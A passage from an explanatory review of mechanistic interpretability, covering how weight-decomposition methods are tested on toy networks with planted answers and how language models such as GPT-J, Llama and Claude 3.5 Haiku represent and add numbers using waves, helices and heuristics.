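The second similarity is stronger evidence than the first. In two dimensions, even five components with random columns would score 0.79 on average, because one of them usually points in roughly the right direction. In ten dimensions, 40 random components would score only about 0.6.

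MMCS can also be perfect when a method has separated nothing. If one component contained the whole of *W* and the others were empty, every column would match perfectly and both scores would be 1. Researchers therefore also need to check that each component contains only one feature. The pictures of the components in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* show that this is true for the five-feature network.

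The method also needed a lot of tuning before it found the right components. In the two-dimensional network, it worked only after the researchers changed how it calculates importance, and the same change didn't help elsewhere. This kind of tuning relies on knowing the right components in advance, which isn't possible with a language model, so a good score after heavy tuning may overstate how well the method would do on one.

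### When the planted answer is in doubt

A second test network was meant to perform more calculations than it has neurons. It receives 100 numbers, most of them zero, and must output *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each, using only 50 neurons. The trained network had a lower loss than it would have had if it used one neuron per number, getting 50 right and ignoring the rest. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports components that each handle one of the 100 numbers, although some also partly handle a second.

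The researchers tested the components by removing half of them at random. The output usually changed little when they spared the components for the numbers in use, but the error rose sharply when they removed those as well. This shows that the components are largely specialised, though some removals that spared the components in use also caused large errors, apparently because a removed component had a second function.

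*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* later questioned what this network computes. The network carries its 100 inputs along random directions that aren't exactly perpendicular, so each input leaks slightly into the others. In effect, the network is trained to handle this mixing as well as compute the 100 ReLU functions. Its advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

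The criticism undermines the claim that the second network performs 100 separate calculations with 50 neurons, but it doesn't affect the results for overlapping features in the first network. If that claim is wrong, so is the list of parts that a method is supposed to find in the second network. Designing a training task around a particular solution doesn't guarantee that the network will learn that solution, so researchers still have to analyse the trained network, as they did for modular addition.

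### Splitting gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, use planted features to test a related method. For each input, the method calculates a gradient, which measures how changing each weight would move the network's output towards or away from its output for a second, randomly chosen input. It then looks for directions in weight space, called subnetworks, such that a few of them can be combined to rebuild the gradient for any input.

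One of their four toy networks allows an unusually detailed check of the method. It has ten inputs, five hidden neurons and ten outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The researchers drew these 100 weights at random between 0 and 3. The method found ten subnetworks, one for each input, and the weights calculated from them explained 92% of the variance in the original weights, apart from their overall scale. The subnetworks therefore matched the right inputs and largely captured the relative sizes of the weights.

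In these networks, the reconstruction error was a poor guide to whether the method had found the right parts. The error was 6.4% in the network with planted weights and 19% in the network with five features in two dimensions, yet the method found almost exactly the right directions in the second network. In a deeper network that squares each of its five inputs, the method found one subnetwork per input despite an error of 32%. The researchers think they may have let the method use too few subnetworks at a time.

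Chrisman and colleagues split one attention block of a story-writing model with eight million parameters into 100 subnetworks, with an error of 40%. Some of the subnetworks look easy to interpret, such as one that predicts "you" after "Thank", and the researchers say that most of the 100 correspond to something a person could recognise. But they chose the examples in their main table by hand and leave readers to label the full set. For one block of an image network, the error was 23%, but many of the subnetworks seemed harder to interpret.

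The toy networks were built with known parts, so we could check that the method had found the right ones even when its error was high. We don't have a known answer for the story model, so we can't tell whether the 40% error is harmless or means that the method missed something important.

### Decomposing a whole language model

The first method for splitting weights needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for anything beyond toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute and is more robust. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), this version uses only components with one input and one output direction, and trains a separate function to predict which components matter for each input. It recovered the planted answers in toy models better than the first method and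 avoided the problem of components that were too short.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends this method to a language model with 67 million parameters. Excluding embeddings, it has about 28 million, a third as many as GPT2-small. The researchers trained the model on a large collection of ordinary text and split all 24 weight matrices in its four layers. This produced about 10,000 parts that are in use, and an average of 205 of them matter for any one token.

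The main change is a stricter test of which components matter, which requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant components is switched on, fully or partly. This rules out a method that invents a separate component for every text in the training data, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text. Switching on only that component would give a perfect output, but the components together would form a lookup table that explains nothing about the model. The lookup table fails the stricter test because the extra components interfere with the right one.

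There are far too many combinations to try them all, so training tests some at random and also searches for the one that damages the output most. This search is why the researchers call the method adversarial parameter decomposition.

The results are good in some respects. Many of the parts have a recognisable role, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". To test this more systematically, the researchers gave a language model several texts in which a part matters and one in which it doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. After the researchers filtered out low importance scores, the parts did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders.

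The method also explained some of the attention layers, which LIB had mostly failed to explain. One pair of parts works across several attention heads to make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing one of the two parts sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other parts of the same matrix had little effect.

But the parts do not fully reproduce the model's behaviour, as its loss on new text shows.

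| Parts switched on | Loss | Share of the original training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the important parts, the model does about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. This is similar to the result for the GPT-4 autoencoder described earlier, although that autoencoder replaced only one layer. The comparison is rough because training may have been more efficient for one of the two models than for the other.

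The search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts reveals a more serious problem. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, so some combinations can ruin the output completely. The researchers don't expect or want perfect robustness, because an intensive search can exploit tiny effects that would never matter in practice, but they say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

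### Did the toy networks predict these results?

As in the toy networks, the method didn't keep splitting features into smaller ones when applied to the language model. When the researchers increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the same stability in every network that its authors decomposed with this method or the previous one, including toy networks with known answers.

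The toy networks were less useful for predicting how faithful the decomposition would be. The earlier version had recovered the planted answers, which showed that it could find the right parts, but according to the paper no one had measured how well its results held up under the most damaging combinations. Decomposing the language model also required an extra penalty on parts that matter too often, which the earlier version did not use.

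A hypothetical toy network helped explain why. It packs 64 small circuits, in eight groups, into layers of 21 neurons, and uses only one circuit at a time. Merging the eight circuits in a group gives one part that still reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Without the extra penalty, nothing pushes the method to separate them. The researchers saw signs of the same problem in some of their decompositions, where one part seemed to do two unrelated jobs.

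The planted networks tested the assumption that probably made LIB fail, and they helped researchers find faults in later methods. But they didn't show how much of a language model's performance a decomposition would preserve.

### Programs built into transformers

Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know the program, so they can check whether a method finds every step of it, but the weights don't resemble those of a trained network. Tracr also gives each of the program's variables its own dimensions by default, so LIB could have done well on such a network without anyone noticing its problem with superposition.

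InterpBench (2024) is a compromise between compiled and ordinary networks. It trains transformers to carry out known programs. The training method copies activations from one run into another and rewards the network for changing its output as the program would. It also penalises the network when parts outside the intended circuit affect the output. The resulting weights are more realistic than Tracr's, and researchers still know which attention heads and layers carry out each step. But the training forces the network to use the intended circuit, so the benchmark can't show how a network would have arranged the calculation by itself. Knowing which layer holds a variable also doesn't show which directions in that layer represent it.

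The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (2025), uses ordinary language models, for which no complete answer is known. One part scores how well a method finds the components and connections that a model needs for a task. The other part tests whether a method can find where the model represents a variable that it plausibly uses, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. This part changes the representation that the method found and checks whether the model's output changes as predicted. A method can do well on this test and still miss every feature that the researchers hadn't thought of.

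On the test with variables, the best method learned from labelled examples, while SAE features did no better than plain neurons. This complicates the explanation for LIB's failure, because if superposition were the only obstacle, SAEs, which are designed to undo it, should have done better than neurons. Allowing for more features than dimensions was evidently not enough to find these variables. Superposition may still be present, since SAEs have other weaknesses.

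## Do language models add numbers the way the small networks do?

Language models represent numbers partly as waves, as the small modular addition networks do, and at least some of them use these waves to add. The evidence that they follow the clock algorithm is weaker, because the researchers who proposed this could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. Other researchers describe language models as using many rough rules or two parallel calculations. The finding about waves carried over from small networks to language models, but LIB, a method that had done well on small networks, failed on GPT2-small.

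### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found the waves in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", using numbers up to 260. This is ordinary addition, so the answer is 108 and nothing wraps round. After fine-tuning, the model answered 99.7% of new questions correctly.

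Each layer's output can be converted into scores for the possible answers, and a Fourier transform splits those scores into waves. The strongest short waves repeat about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers. A wave with a period of 2 separates even answers from odd ones, and a wave with a period of 10 depends only on the last digit. Longer waves raise the scores of all the numbers near the right answer. For 15 + 93, the five largest waves were enough to give 108 the highest score.

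To test whether the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about ten or less) from the outputs of different layers. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Layers changed | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Neurons | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the explanation. Without the long waves in the neuron layers, answers were typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Without the short waves in the attention layers, answers were wrong by less than 6.

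Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in the number embeddings of several pretrained models (models already trained on large amounts of text), so fine-tuning didn't create the waves. They also found them in the layer outputs of GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 when these models were given only four worked examples in the prompt. They could examine only the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Between 87% and 100% of these three models' errors were multiples of ten, which is weak evidence for waves because a person who forgets to carry also makes errors of ten.

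### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. These models have between six and eight billion parameters. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They describe the activations for a number *a* as a weighted combination of nine quantities:

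*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The line has no counterpart in modular addition, where 0 follows 112. Ordinary addition needs something like it, because all four waves repeat every 100 numbers and so have the same values at 8 and 108.

The researchers tested the helix by copying activations between runs. Suppose the model is given 12 + 59, but its activations for 12 are replaced with those it had for 36 in another run. The score for the new sum, 95, should rise. If the helix captures everything the model uses, activations rebuilt from it should raise that score as much as the real ones do. In GPT-J, copying the real activations raised the new sum's score by 8.34 at the best layer. Activations rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Circles without the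 straight line gave 6.83, nine PCA directions gave 6.13, and a polynomial in *a* gave 3.09.

This comparison is also a small test of feature-finding in a language model. Nine features chosen with the waves in mind did better than the nine that PCA found. The advantage remained when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, and the effect disappeared when they shuffled the numbers before fitting. But PCA did better than the helix on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so the helix doesn't include everything the model represents about a number.

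After the embedding, attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position in the text. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. In some layers, a helix for *a* + *b* with nine quantities reproduced the effect of the activations at the last position better than 27 PCA directions did. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the test problems. Replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly three quarters of that performance.

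Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the neurons combine the two helices using the trigonometric identities of the clock algorithm, but they couldn't find this calculation in the model. They have therefore shown only that GPT-J has the clock algorithm's inputs and outputs. The pizza algorithm, or a table of answers, could have produced the same helix for the sum.

The helix for the sum also fits Llama3.1-8B less well, although Llama is the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm. Its neurons are gated, meaning each multiplies two quantities together, which could allow calculations that the simpler neurons in GPT-J and Pythia don't perform.

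### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They concluded that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rough rules, rather than a single algorithm. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder. For 226 − 68, each matching neuron raises the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest.

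The researchers first located the attention heads and neuron layers that together accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on the four basic arithmetic operations. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough. They plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and compared the pattern with a list of possible rules, counting a match if the two overlapped by more than 60%. By this standard, 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

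They then removed all the neurons matched to one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems covered by the rule, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons matched to several of a problem's rules lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons matched to unrelated rules.

These ablations show that the neurons matter for the problems they respond to. They are weaker evidence that the rules describe what the neurons do, because removing a neuron that is strongly active on a problem would tend to reduce accuracy whether or not the rule describes it correctly. Nikankin and colleagues drew up the list of rules by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that human categories may not match the model's.

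The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals during training. The rules developed gradually, and the researchers found no earlier mechanism that the rules replaced. The small networks, by contrast, first memorise their training pairs and later switch to waves. But the researchers started at step 23,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, because earlier versions were poor at arithmetic. They could have missed a change before then.

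### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a third account, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer, another works out its last digit, and later parts of the model combine the two results. According to a review of the more detailed paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the second path includes a feature that works like an entry in a lookup table. It is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

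If the rough path estimates 92, the combined answer is 95, because 95 is the closest number that ends in 5. If the estimate were 89, the closest would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten. The method therefore works whenever the estimate is less than 5 from the right answer. It needs no separate step for carrying the 1, because the estimate already includes the ten that comes from 6 + 9.

Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten is too rough, because it gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105. Rounding both to the nearest five is always precise enough, because it changes each number by at most 2 and the total by at most 4.

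GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its wrong answers are ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28% of the time. Answers that were ten too low weren't especially common when the last digits added up to ten or more, which suggests that the model wasn't failing to carry. They attribute the errors to the step that turns the helix into scores, where the wave with a period of 10 also raises the scores of answers ten away from the right one.

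When asked how it found 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. Its explanation therefore can't serve as a known answer for testing these methods. Even on short prompts, the tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it shows may come from the tracing tools themselves.

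### How far the accounts conflict

The path for the last digit performs addition modulo 10. On a clock with a period of 10, each increase of 1 moves the hand 36 degrees. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of numbers ending in 5. A lookup table gives the same result without using the order of the digits.

The size of the problem could decide whether a model learns a table or the clock. There are only 55 ways to combine two last digits if their order doesn't matter, so a table can be small. A small network that adds modulo 113 would need a table with thousands of entries, so weight decay favours the clock. A language model could therefore have waves in its embeddings and still look up the last digit.

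The rules described by Nikankin and colleagues also overlap with the waves. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a wave with a period of 2, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 helps estimate the answer's rough size. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as part of a larger mechanism that includes many other features.

Someone who classified the neurons of a small modular addition network one at a time might also call them a bag of heuristics, because each is active for a broad range of inputs and raises the scores of several answers. Yip and colleagues could describe them as parts of one algorithm because the neurons' preferred directions are spread around a circle. Matching a language model's neurons to rules one by one can't show whether they are arranged in a similar way.

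Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the important neurons in Llama3-8B have patterns unlike those they found in GPT-J. The attention and neuron layers also seem to play different roles in different models. In GPT-2-XL, removing the short waves from the neuron layers hardly reduced accuracy, while in GPT-J the neurons do most of the computation that produces the sum.

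Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally that one language model can contain both compact circuits and cruder heuristics. The evidence on addition fits this view better than the view that every model uses a single clean algorithm.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A small addition network is given every problem in the same form, but a language model may be given the same sum as an equation, a story or a line of Python. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for the most important arithmetic neurons for each form in three Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. They found a compact set of neurons that was important for all three forms. The overlap between forms was greatest when they kept the 50 to 100 highest-ranked neurons in each layer, and it shrank when they included more.

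Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers. They conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

The result shows that the later layers read the answer in much the same way whatever the form of the problem. It is less informative about how the model adds, because the researchers copied neurons only from the layers where the right answer was already readable from the activations. The copied activations may therefore have contained the answer. The researchers also classified the neurons with Nikankin and colleagues' rules, so the study doesn't test those rules against the clock algorithm.

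Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, made the small network's task a little more like language. Their two-layer transformer adds modulo 59, but some of the numbers appear as variables. Given "b = 17" and then "b + 19", for instance, it should answer 36. The first layer links each variable to its number, and attention in the second layer fetches the numbers needed. The neurons then add them the same way they would for 17 + 19.

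The inputs to these neurons closely matched the waves known from earlier work on modular addition. When the researchers ran the part that adds by itself on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, it made two errors (99.94% accuracy). The full network also got 99.4% of test problems right on pairs of numbers that had never appeared in training, either directly or as variables.

This is good evidence that an addition mechanism can keep its form when it is part of a larger calculation. The task is still far from what a language model does, since it has a prime modulus and only one kind of sentence. Exoo and colleagues also analysed only one training run in detail, although they expect other runs to give similar results.

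### Why the waves carried over

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary addition alone is not enough for a network to learn a wave with a period of 10, even though last digits repeat every ten numbers. They retrained GPT-2-XL from random weights, using only addition questions. It reached 94.4% accuracy, but they found no short waves in its embeddings or layers. It estimated the answer's size and was often wrong by one.

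GPT-2-XL receives each number in these questions as a single symbol, so its input doesn't show that 108 ends in 8. The sums would also be correct if people wrote numbers in base seven. Since nothing in the questions requires a period of 10, the period must come from the pretraining text, where people count and round in tens. Modular addition is different because wrapping around is part of the task, and small networks that start from random weights learn waves for it.

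An experiment with GPT-2-small supports this explanation. The model reached only 54% accuracy when it was trained on the addition questions from random weights. It reached 100% with each of five seeds when it started with the pretrained model's number embeddings and everything else random. A more direct test would be to pretrain a model on text in which all numbers are in base eight. If the explanation is right, that model's strongest short waves should have periods of 2, 4 and 8 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

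Base ten would also explain why different language models learn the same periods while the small networks don't. With a prime modulus, every frequency is equally good, because renumbering the symbols can turn any frequency into any other without changing the sums. The random starting weights then determine which ones the network uses. In base-ten text, some periods are more useful than others, so language models trained on it would tend to learn the same ones.

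Waves also help with precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding numbers along the best straight line through GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99. The line explained 99.7% of the variance, but for sums up to 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. If the remaining 0.3% were random error, each number would typically be about 1.6 places from its correct position, which is too far to tell neighbouring numbers apart. On a circle with a period of 10, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. The small networks use several frequencies for a similar reason.

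The comparison also depends on how models receive numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nikankin and colleagues, and Naganna and colleagues all worked with models that treat a number of up to three digits as one symbol, as the small networks do. Google's Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into single digits, so it needs extra steps to combine them. The language models in these studies date from 2019 to 2024 and had to answer immediately. Newer models that write out their working can add one digit at a time in the text, which is a different task.

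### Five ways in which a mechanism can be the same

Whether language models add the way the small networks do depends on what counts as the same mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five respects in which a finding about one network may hold for another. The parts may do the same job (function), appear at the same stage of training (development), sit at a similar depth in the network (position), connect to other parts in the same way (relations), or have the same geometry (configuration).

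| Respect | Small modular addition networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Add with waves | Use waves together with other features |
| Development | Accuracy on new pairs jumps late in training | Rules form gradually in Pythia-6.9B |
| Position | One layer is enough | GPT-J builds the sum in layers 14 to 18 of 28 |
| Relations | Attention brings the numbers together before the neurons finish the sum | The order is the same in GPT-J |
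| Configuration | Circles, with frequencies that vary by seed | Circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a line |

Language models most resemble the small networks in their use of circles and the order of their steps. The two are much less alike in how they develop during training, which is unsurprising because their training data differ so much.

Trott compared models in some of these respects using a simpler mechanism, attention heads that attend to the previous token. The comparison covered nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In almost every case, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Larger models developed them somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions in the network varied much more, even between seeds of the same model. Because positions varied this much among closely related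 models trained on the same data, a difference in position between a toy network and a language model is only weak evidence of whether the two share a mechanism.

### Image networks

This comparison is harder to start for CIFAR-10. Researchers studying language models already knew of a mechanism from small networks, so they knew which waves to look for. For the CIFAR-10 networks used to test LIB, there is one interpreted direction, which separates animals from vehicles, but no account of how the network computes it. The closest comparison between small and large image networks is by Filan and colleagues, who studied clusters of neurons and got different results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet.

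Edge detectors are a more promising candidate. Zhou and colleagues mention that the early layers of vision models commonly contain wave-like features that help detect edges and textures. Edges matter in both small and large photographs, so training on either could lead a convolutional network to learn such features, much as base ten gives different language models the same periods. The networks in the LIB experiments are fully connected, so they are a poor place to look for these features.

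Researchers could also look for a single direction that separates animals from vehicles at each depth of a large image model, then change its value and see whether the predicted class moves from one group to the other. In the small networks, LIB found such a direction even in the pixels. A model that relies on shapes would probably have one only in its later layers, which would mean that it shares the feature with the small networks but computes it differently.
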